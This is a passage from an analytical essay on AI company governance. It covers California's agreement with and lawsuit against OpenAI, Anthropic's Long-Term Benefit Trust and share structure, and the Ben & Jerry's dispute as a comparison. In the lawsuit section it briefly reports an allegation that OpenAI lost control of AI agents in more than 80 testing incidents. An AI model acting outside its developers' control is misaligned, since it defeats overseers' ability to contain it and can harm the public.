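The October agreement has a stronger democratic basis than any other part of OpenAI's governance. Elected officials negotiated and published it, and California can sue over a breach. OpenAI also gave up a plan it had already announced. The agreement is a real improvement in accountability over a board that chose its own successors and in practice answered to staff and investors.

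The public saw little of the bargaining, however. Jennings called it "a long and intensive negotiation", and Bonta described "extensive negotiations" in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The petitioners could send letters, but they couldn't propose amendments or force a vote, as an opposition party can in a legislature. Some secrecy was reasonable because the officials had to examine confidential finances, and a private threat to sue may win more than a public hearing. But the secrecy makes it hard to judge what the officials asked for and failed to get.

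The agreement also reflects the interests of the people who elect California's attorney general. Its opening pages emphasize OpenAI's jobs, offices and tax payments in the state, and OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters there. Bonta had good reason to want this, but it does not help someone in Kenya who faces the same cyber risks. California also has a lot of money at stake. AI-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

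Attorneys general have these powers over OpenAI only because its founders started it as a charity in 2015. No charity controls Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so no attorney general can demand the same terms from them. Legislatures gave attorneys general the power to supervise charities long before anyone had to decide whether to release an AI model that could attack computer networks. The officials used it imaginatively, but a mandate to protect charitable assets is a weak substitute for a law that limits AI.

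### After the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the first major test of the new arrangement. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 he sued the Foundation and the company.

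The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights a community shares. Neither claim relies on charity law. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight.

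Bonta probably had practical reasons for this choice. Under charity law he would have to connect a failed test to the directors' loyalty to their mission, whereas the other two laws let him challenge the testing itself. Those laws also apply to companies that no charity controls. But the Foundation, whose safety committee was supposed to prevent such failures, is still a defendant.

The complaint also raises doubts about the access California had negotiated. OpenAI had promised to supply "timely information about its operations" for its regular meetings with Bonta's office. A year later, Bonta accuses it of "thwarting" his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which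 it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the higher figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The allegations were unproven when Bonta filed them, and OpenAI may have good answers to some of them.

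The financial penalties could be trivial. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, though a different count could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more, because a judge could enforce it even if the company's leadership disagreed.

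In September, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general also urged Congress to act immediately to regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

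## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic began as a business and has no charity for attorneys general to supervise. A private trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is responsible for protecting its mission, and the trustees elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and trustees have since picked their own successors.

### Why Anthropic created the trust

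Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. In 2021, the year they started the company, they wrote an early version of the trust into their agreement with investors. This "Long-Term Benefit Committee" did not have to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to look for weaknesses in the design with help from outside lawyers. It then amended its charter to create the current arrangement.

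Anthropic explained its reasons for the Trust in a 2023 announcement using the economic idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in a transaction. Customers and suppliers can hold out for better terms, but a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted intruder had no deal to negotiate. Company law lets only shareholders elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic therefore expected ordinary corporate governance to serve outsiders worse as externalities grew, and it thought the externalities of AI might be "unprecedentedly large".

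Becoming a public benefit corporation solved only part of this problem, because it lets directors weigh outsiders' interests but doesn't let outsiders make them do so. Anthropic wanted the trust to give directors a reason to consider those interests, since directors whom the trustees can replace have to take the trustees' concerns seriously. It expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and stay out of everyday business. For example, they might make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to test a future model for catastrophic risks rather than rush to sell it.

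Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The founders therefore wanted a structure that committed the company to safety and still let investors make money.

The argument from externalities is a good reason to give someone the job of protecting outsiders, but a weaker reason to let the company choose that person. Factories impose externalities too, and people who live downwind would not usually accept a panel picked by the factory's owners as a substitute for a pollution law. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate".

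### How the trust works

Unlike a family trust, Anthropic's is a purpose trust, a form Delaware law allows, in which trustees serve a stated aim rather than particular people. The aim, which is also the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This does not make humanity a beneficiary with a right to sue. As Morley and colleagues explain, the trust agreement instead lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Trustees who fail in their duties can therefore be sued mostly by the people they are meant to oversee.

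The trust's main power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic phased this power in as the company passed certain dates or raised certain amounts of money. The trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, and was guaranteed a majority within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that a slow start would leave time to fix mistakes. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust controls four of them.

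The trustees advise the company's leaders on AI's risks and effects on society, but they do not run the company or approve its models. The company must notify them before it takes certain major steps. The charter's examples include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong. According to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, the trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic's announcement and the lawyers' account mention only a right to notice. To stop something, the trustees would probably have to act through the directors they elect.

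The trustees have better access to information than many outside overseers. A separate agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. This right is useful, given that OpenAI's former directors testified that they could not trust what their chief executive told them. But trustees still need to know what to ask for, and the company initially decides whether an exception applies.

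Trustees serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees elect the new ones. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they do not have to consult the public. Anthropic pays trustees for their time but gives them no shares or part of its profits, according to its announcement of one appointment. Short terms let trustees drop a colleague who performs badly, but a trustee who falls out with the others may not last long either.

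### The trustees since 2023

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Only one of them, Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026.

| Trustee | Background | Years on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 |
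| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | 2023 to 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health and development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
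| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

Stubbs's appointment brought the trust to four members and left one seat vacant, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. For much of 2026, the trust had only three members. Bahl and Robinson left in January as Cuéllar joined, and Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar were the only trustees until July, including in May, when investors valued the company at $965 billion. After Cuéllar left in August, Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke were the only trustees for another eleven weeks.

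The trust's expertise has also changed. Its first members included the alignment researcher Christiano and several people from global health and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The four trustees of October 2026 specialise in global health, national security, economics and physics. None made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's prospectus still lists that field first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. The newsletter thezvi concludes in its coverage of the prospectus that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

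The trustees' limited technical expertise in AI may matter less than it seems to, because their main task is to choose directors and they can ask specialists about a model's test results. Stubbs has also written about the difficulty of reproducing research when AI models answer the same question differently. But the trust was created partly to have people who could recognise an extreme danger before the market did, and a former central banker may find that hard without help.

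Bernanke's appointment shows that a trustee can have expertise without a public mandate. Congress created the office he held at the Federal Reserve, and two presidents nominated him to it, with the Senate confirming him each time. Shah praised the "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" he showed there and called this the standard for trustees. Bernanke presumably brought the same judgement to Anthropic, but his appointment there required only the support of the trustees in office, after they had consulted the company.

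Keeping trustees from owning shares removes one financial reason to please the company, but the prospect of a well-paid job there afterwards could be another. When Cuéllar joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) quoted his hope that decisions about AI would remain "grounded in the broader public interest". In August he became the company's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. He was well qualified for the post, having helped lead a study that informed California's AI transparency law, and there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected what he did as a trustee.

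### Which directors the trust has elected

The trust's first appointees included Jay Kreps, a technology executive, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. They were followed by Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops infers that the trust did, because shareholders had filled the other seats.

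Bilanz reported in October that the trust determines four of the seven directors, but according to loops, Kreps had resigned in May and his seat was still vacant on October 7. These accounts can both be true if Bilanz included the vacant seat. None of the reports on the prospectus names a fourth director whom the trust elected, so the trust probably controlled four seats in October and had filled three.

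The vacancy left three directors from the trust alongside Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter then in force let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split along these lines over releasing a model, his side would have won. Nothing suggests that such a vote took place, and Razavi had no obligation to side with the founders, but the trust had let its majority lapse for at least four months.

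### Shares and votes since the listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on November 19, 2026. Public investors now own part of the company, but its new structure gives them much less control than an ordinary shareholder vote would. It has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
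| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The Founder LLC | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters only | No |

Thezvi identifies Google and Amazon as holders of Class N shares, which have no votes. These normally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the trust and will give money to charitable causes, will also hold non-voting shares, equal to 5% of the company's shares.

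Anthropic's seven founders formed a company, the Founder LLC, to hold a single Class F share. That share's votes grow with the number of other votes, so it keeps about 50.1% of the total. If all the other shares together carry 1,000 votes, it carries about 1,004, and if Anthropic issues enough stock to bring the other votes to 2,000, it carries about 2,008. The founders can therefore sell new stock to raise money, or sell some of their own, without losing control of general shareholder votes. With ordinary supervoting shares, a founder with 100 votes out of 190 would drop from 53% to 36% if the company issued another 90 one-vote shares.

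According to Financial Express, each founder who remains in the LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. Four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the company's general votes. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela would need two more founders to do so. Together the founders have somewhat more than 50.1%, because each also holds more than 240 million Class A shares, counting some stock options and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares he votes on someone else's behalf.

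In its draft prospectus, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported. They may well be, since they know the technology, left OpenAI together and have pledged 80% of their personal stakes in the company to charity, but this assessment comes from their own company. Anthropic also acknowledged to investors that the interests of the trust, the LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

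The trust elects four directors, and the founders' majority does not apply to those seats. The founders decide the other three because the Founder LLC votes on them alongside the Class A shareholders and has more votes than they do. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these three seats, and the draft had not yet named anyone for the third.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list, treats a company as "controlled" when one holder has more than half the votes for its directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, so it can skip some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance, which would otherwise consist of independent directors. This is an odd result, because Anthropic set up the trust to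 make its board more independent of management. The damage is limited, because the trustees choose four directors regardless of the committee's views, and the audit and pay committees remain fully independent.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its two members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. The committee's formal powers are less clear than those of the OpenAI Foundation's committee, which can halt a release. KSL reports who sits on Anthropic's committee but mentions no similar power.

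The founders' control will end eventually. A founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the company cause for removal. When no more than two founders or their successors remain, the Class F share expires over a transition period. Class A shareholders can then outvote the remaining founders on general matters, while the trust keeps its majority of the board.

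At that point the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Shareholders would vote on one group a year, so replacing the whole board would take longer. Companies once used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers for this reason. A hostile buyer could not win a majority while the trust elects most of the directors, so the staggered terms would matter more if Class T disappeared too. Anthropic has planned for that case, and its directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose.

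### Replacing the chief executive

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei because he insists on releasing a model they consider dangerous. They cannot dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can elect and remove directors, who appoint the chief executive.

With all seven board seats filled, four votes are enough to replace him. The four directors from the trust can together do this over the objections of both Amodeis and the seventh director. If one of the four refuses, the trustees can remove that director and elect someone willing. The trust's own voting rules determine how many trustees must agree. If a simple majority suffices, three of the four trustees who were in office in October could start the process.

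With the fourth seat vacant, the trust's three directors would need to persuade one of the other directors to support the plan, or wait for the trustees to fill the seat. Under the tie-break rule in the pre-listing charter, Amodei presumably could not have cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have removed him either.

Even a successful dismissal might leave him with a good deal of power. The trust cannot take away his seat on the board, because the founders and Class A shareholders elect that director. He would apparently keep his vote in the Founder LLC too, since dismissal without cause is not among the reported grounds for losing it. His fellow founders could keep re-electing him to the board, and a new chief executive would have to manage them, including several who run important parts of the company.

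After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The extra step between trustees and management makes a sudden dismissal less likely. But OpenAI's board failed because it could not keep the staff and investors on its side, even though it had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and the extra step doesn't solve that problem. If most of Anthropic's researchers threatened to follow Amodei elsewhere, the directors chosen by the trust would face much the same choice.

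### Changing or overruling the trust

Anthropic had to make the trust hard to abolish, or investors could have got rid of it the first time it cost them money. But it was also an untested design, and a mistake that nobody could correct might have been just as damaging. In 2023 the company and its lawyers described three ways to make major changes:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on them.
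- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on them, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the directors.
- A sufficiently large majority of shareholders could make them without the trustees' consent.

The time limit on the second route makes sense because, without it, the trustees could have rewritten the rules with directors they had chosen themselves once they could choose most of the board. Morley and colleagues called the third route a "failsafe" that protects shareholders from the trustees. The majority it requires was to grow over time, as Anthropic learned more and the stakes rose.

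Neither account gave the size of that majority. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, said shareholders might be able to override the trust easily and noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the thresholds. Reports before the listing put the figure at 85% of shareholder votes. If so, the override was hard to use, because shareholders with just over 15% of the votes could block it.

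The drafting lawyers had written the amendment process into the charter as well as the trust agreement. By October 2026, however, loops could find no override in the charter, which let Class T stock convert into ordinary shares only with the consent of both the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Loops concluded that any provision for overriding the trustees must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

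After the listing, if the 85% requirement survived and covered all general votes, the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9%, or about 70% of the votes that everyone else held, to overrule the trust. The other shareholders, with 49.9% between them, could not overrule it without the founders.

Thezvi instead reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The Class E shares carry votes only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters", and thezvi reports that employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. They expire when the founders' Class F share does. If those matters include changes to the trust, employees' Class E shares could supply the votes that the founders lack, and public shareholders' consent might not be necessary.

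This is one commentator's interpretation, and much depends on the exact percentages. If it is correct, people who work at the company now largely control a safeguard the lawyers designed to protect shareholders. In the example of the dismissed chief executive, his six co-founders could ask the staff to help them change the trust and would not have to persuade the pension funds that bought shares in November. Employees who have promised their stock to charity have less to gain from a higher share price than those who plan to keep it, but they still work for the founders.

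Publishing the trust agreement would settle most of these questions. According to Bilanz, its terms were still secret on October 22, four days before Anthropic filed its public prospectus. Loops had expected that the company might release the agreement as part of the listing. The prospectus discloses much more about the trust's powers than Anthropic had before, but it only summarizes them, and Financial Express' account of the revised November version doesn't mention a published agreement. It is therefore uncertain whether the full agreement is now public, or whether a separate voting agreement is. The trust is apparently a party to that second agreement, which could commit it to choosing directors in a particular way.

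### Five questions for the trust

The source of the trust's legal authority is fairly clear. Anthropic and its investors amended the charter, as Delaware law allowed. Investors who bought shares in November also accepted the arrangement, at least in the sense that Anthropic had told them about it. But the people a dangerous model would harm had no part in this, and no legislature gave the trustees the job of representing them. The founders' authority over general shareholder votes has the same basis.

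The trustees answer mainly to one another, through a yearly vote on whether to keep them. The company and some of its larger shareholders can sue to enforce the trust, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers. Everyone with these powers has a stake in Anthropic or owes their position to it. Owning no shares makes the trustees more independent of the company but not answerable to anyone outside it. The OpenAI Foundation is more answerable to outsiders because elected attorneys general can enforce its charitable purpose.

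Outsiders have few ways to contest the trust's decisions. The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over the directors' balancing duty, but the court in such a case would not decide whether the trustees had chosen the directors well.

The trust publishes very little. Anthropic announces new trustees and describes their qualifications, but does not disclose how the trustees voted, whom else they considered or what advice they gave before a major release. The trust could keep commercial secrets and still explain, for example, why Kreps's seat stayed vacant for so long.

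The power to remove the trustees or reduce their authority lies with the trustees, the shareholders and perhaps the employees. The public could intervene only through a new law.

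## Who can overrule the boards and trustees

Anyone who sets up a body to protect an AI company's mission, such as OpenAI's nonprofit board or Anthropic's trust, has to decide who can dismiss its members. Giving that power to investors, founders or staff makes the body answerable to the people it should be restraining, while giving it to nobody leaves the body unaccountable. The public can't dismiss the members in either case.

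Suppose Anthropic's trustees want to keep a profitable model off the market for six months because it helps intruders break into hospitals. Investors who could dismiss the trustees would have a reason to do so, and trustees who expected that might never raise the subject. But trustees whom nobody could dismiss might hold back a safe and useful model for five years because of an odd theory about their purpose. Allowing only a very large majority of shareholders to dismiss them is a compromise between these dangers, though it still leaves the decision to shareholders.

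The dilemma only partly applies to the OpenAI Foundation because attorneys general can enforce its charitable purpose, but their involvement might also help investors. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

### The ice-cream directors whom Unilever could not dismiss

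In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) found that, besides OpenAI and Anthropic, only the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's has self-appointed guardians who can overrule investors for a mission that sharply conflicts with profit. Patagonia and Bosch have owners with a mission but no outside investors to overrule. A foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk and a trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, but in both cases the mission fits well with making money.

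When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share power with the Ben & Jerry's board. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations, while the board was mainly responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity. Unilever filled two of the 11 seats. The other nine directors elected the members of their own group, and only a majority of the nine could remove one. The arrangement worked tolerably for two decades. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever agreed to keep it open.

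The arrangement broke down over Israel. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders was inconsistent with its values, and that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse sales in some of these places while selling elsewhere in the country, so the licensee could not leave them out. Unilever had opposed the announcement. The chief executive it had appointed added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the directors publicly disowned the statement.

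Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its market value of about $150 billion over a very short period. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott, because Unilever released disappointing financial results at about the same time. The reaction from US states is easier to trace to the boycott. More than 30 states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's main fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares.

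Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. Fried and Reiter list his departure among the damage from the ice-cream dispute, but the Reuters headline they cite linked it to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor, Nelson Peltz. The dispute may still have contributed, since Peltz had advised Jope to end the boycott.

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by the licensee, Avi Zinger, by giving him the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the disputed territory, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Zinger had previously held a licence that Ben & Jerry's could decline to renew, but he now owned the business, so the directors' attempt to stop the sales had helped to make them permanent.

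Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", meaning that guardians hurt investors and also defeat their own mission. A guardian that costs investors money may be doing what its designers wanted if it protects the public, but it has no defence if it makes the public less safe.

Though they lost, the directors won some concessions. In a December 2022 settlement, Unilever promised to buy from Palestinian almond growers and to pay $5 million over two years to humanitarian and human-rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. The parties later set the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years. In 2024, the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking these promises, which it denied. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, which is a reason to check the paper's account against others,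 though not to dismiss it.

It is also debatable whether the directors were pursuing their mission. Fried and Reiter argue that they were not, because the historical mission concerned issues such as sustainability and farming, and the company's articles described it as "nonpartisan". But the same articles committed Ben & Jerry's to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", which a director could read as permission for almost any campaign. OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity is at least as open to interpretation.

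*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, instead blames the owner, arguing that the danger in such a structure is an unrestrained parent company whose motives differ from its subsidiary's. This fits the end of the story better than the beginning. Unilever couldn't dismiss the nine directors, but it controlled the business, and its lawyers could transfer the Israeli rights without the directors' agreement.

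In 2025 Unilever moved Ben & Jerry's into a separate ice-cream company, which removed Mittal as chair that December and set term limits for the board. Most of the independent directors have since left. Protection from dismissal had kept them on the board for many years, but it did much less to stop others from overriding their decisions. Staff and investors similarly reversed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023.

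### The case for letting investors end the trust

Fried and Reiter treat the OpenAI crisis as a second case of double trouble. They are more hopeful about Anthropic because a large enough majority of its shareholders could dismiss the guardians, a power they call a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that investors would probably never have to use it, since trustees who want to keep their positions will back off when investors strongly object. He also argued that a structure has to work for decades, under successors who may be much less agreeable than the current guardians. Ben & Jerry's had 20 quiet years before its board and owner began fighting.

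This is mainly advice to investors. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch also makes guardians less able to carry out their mission. In a footnote, they say they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians, whom investors cannot dismiss, are good for society. They warn regulators not to rely on companies to install strong guardians voluntarily. A guardian at one company may also achieve little if competitors quickly take up the profitable work it refuses. When Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to start their own companies, neither adopted a guardian.

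The evidence is thin because it comes from only three companies, including an ice cream maker. It does show that people who answer to nobody can harm their own cause. But if guardians back off whenever investors are angry enough, they are least likely to hold firm on decisions where safety costs the most money, which are the decisions Anthropic said it wanted a trust for.

The kill switch has also changed since Fried and Reiter wrote about it in May 2026. Anthropic's first draft prospectus, filed confidentially on June 1, contained no special share for the founders. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a later draft added the share that carries the founders' 50.1% of general votes. If the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's shares, so the other shareholders would decide.

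Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reported that Anthropic told buyers of its ordinary shares that they could not change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote". If general votes still count towards overruling the trust, investors can overrule it only with the founders' help. That would undermine Fried's case for the kill switch, which was that it protected investors. The trust would also depend partly on the restraint of the people who run the company it oversees.

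### Pressure that doesn't need a vote

A trust can lose its influence even if nobody votes to end it. Roberto Tallarita, who also teaches at Harvard Law School, wrote in the Harvard Business Review soon after Altman's return that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need enormous amounts of money. Fried and Reiter, who quote him, accept that guardians may do too little but think scholars have overlooked the risk that guardians do too much.

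Investors who supply money in stages can press the board for concessions each time the company needs more. A cloud provider can use its control of computing power to get better terms. Employees paid largely in shares may resist a delay that lowers the share price, and a founder whom the company can't easily replace can threaten to leave. A trustee who owns no shares has no personal financial motive, but still has to consider whether the company can pay its bills.

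Thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic has committed itself to about $450 billion of cloud-computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Thezvi's own estimate is nearer $800 billion. The lower figure, spread evenly over ten years, comes to $45 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If the trustees wanted the company to withhold its best model for six months, it would still owe about $22.5 billion for computing during the delay. Any director, including one elected by the trust, would find that hard to ignore.

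Anthropic, however, had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in the middle of 2026, so it could survive a costly delay. It also warned investors that its public-benefit purpose might lead it to postpone or give up opportunities even if their shares lost value in the near term, NDTV Profit reported. Shareholders who bought after reading this warning have a weaker complaint if Anthropic does so. But thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and the warning doesn't commit the company to sacrificing any profit.

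In November, Tallarita discussed the filing in a podcast episode, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), including what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Cash reserves help, but so would a legal duty that applied equally to Anthropic's competitors, because Anthropic would then lose fewer customers from a delay. The two companies' boards and trustees cannot create such a duty.

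Tallarita's argument and Fried and Reiter's can both be right about the same board. OpenAI's directors doubted their chief executive for a long time but did little that outsiders could see, then dismissed him in a way they could not sustain. A body that depends on the company for information and money may do too little for years and then act too drastically in an emergency.

### Whether Anthropic's trust was powerless

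The best-known criticism of the trust before the listing was Zach Stein-Perlman's 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not disclosed how large a majority of shareholders could override the trustees, so he worried that a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might be able to form that majority. He also observed that the threat of an override could restrain the trustees even if nobody carried it out, an effect that Fried also expects and welcomes.

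Anthropic answered some of these questions in its 2026 prospectus. It confirmed on the cover that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Concern about Amazon's and Google's influence now seems much less warranted, because their shares carry no general voting rights.

But these disclosures mostly shifted the concern to the founders and employees, who may now be the ones able to overrule the trust. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's special shares cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That may be sensible, but it confirms that the trust is not permanent.

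Stein-Perlman obtained some of the company's charter documents from the state of Delaware and shared them online, where Willison found them in February 2026. Outsiders can check a charter this way because companies must file it with the state, but companies don't have to file a private trust agreement.

Another complaint was that the trust had no power over management. Anthropic partly agreed in 2023, when a spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee. But the directors it elects can, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening at Anthropic. If the trust could cause such a crisis, it has some power, but the trustees wouldn't necessarily win.

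### What the guardians have changed

The trust's clearest achievement is electing directors. That affects who oversees management, but it doesn't show whether the trust has delayed any model's release or improved its safeguards.

According to a press report based on unnamed sources, the trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's technical report on the model neither confirms nor contradicts this. People inside the company may have spoken anonymously because the discussions were confidential, but they may also have wanted the trust to look effective before the listing.

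Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that the trustees' encouragement caused the decision. Anthropic's managers may already have decided to restrict the model when the trustees gave their opinion, or they may have been undecided, in which case the advice could have mattered a great deal. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what the company planned before it consulted the trustees.

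The decisions at OpenAI are just as hard to attribute. The Safety and Security Committee may have insisted on the training pause in August 2026 and on shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September, or it may have heard about both after management had decided. In 2025 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were ready. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

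It is also unclear how often difficult decisions reach the boards and trustees. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reported, so the committee has to step in if it disagrees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule at Anthropic that sends such decisions to the board. Without such a rule, even if the trust elected four excellent directors, they might never vote on a release.

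Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, thinks the 2025 settlement protects OpenAI's nonprofit more than earlier plans would have. But she worries about the directors who also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Paul Christiano attends that board's meetings as a nonvoting observer, which gives the Foundation a second director who can hear the discussions without sharing responsibility for the company's results. Outsiders still can't tell what he or Kolter does with the information.

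### Why silence is hard to interpret

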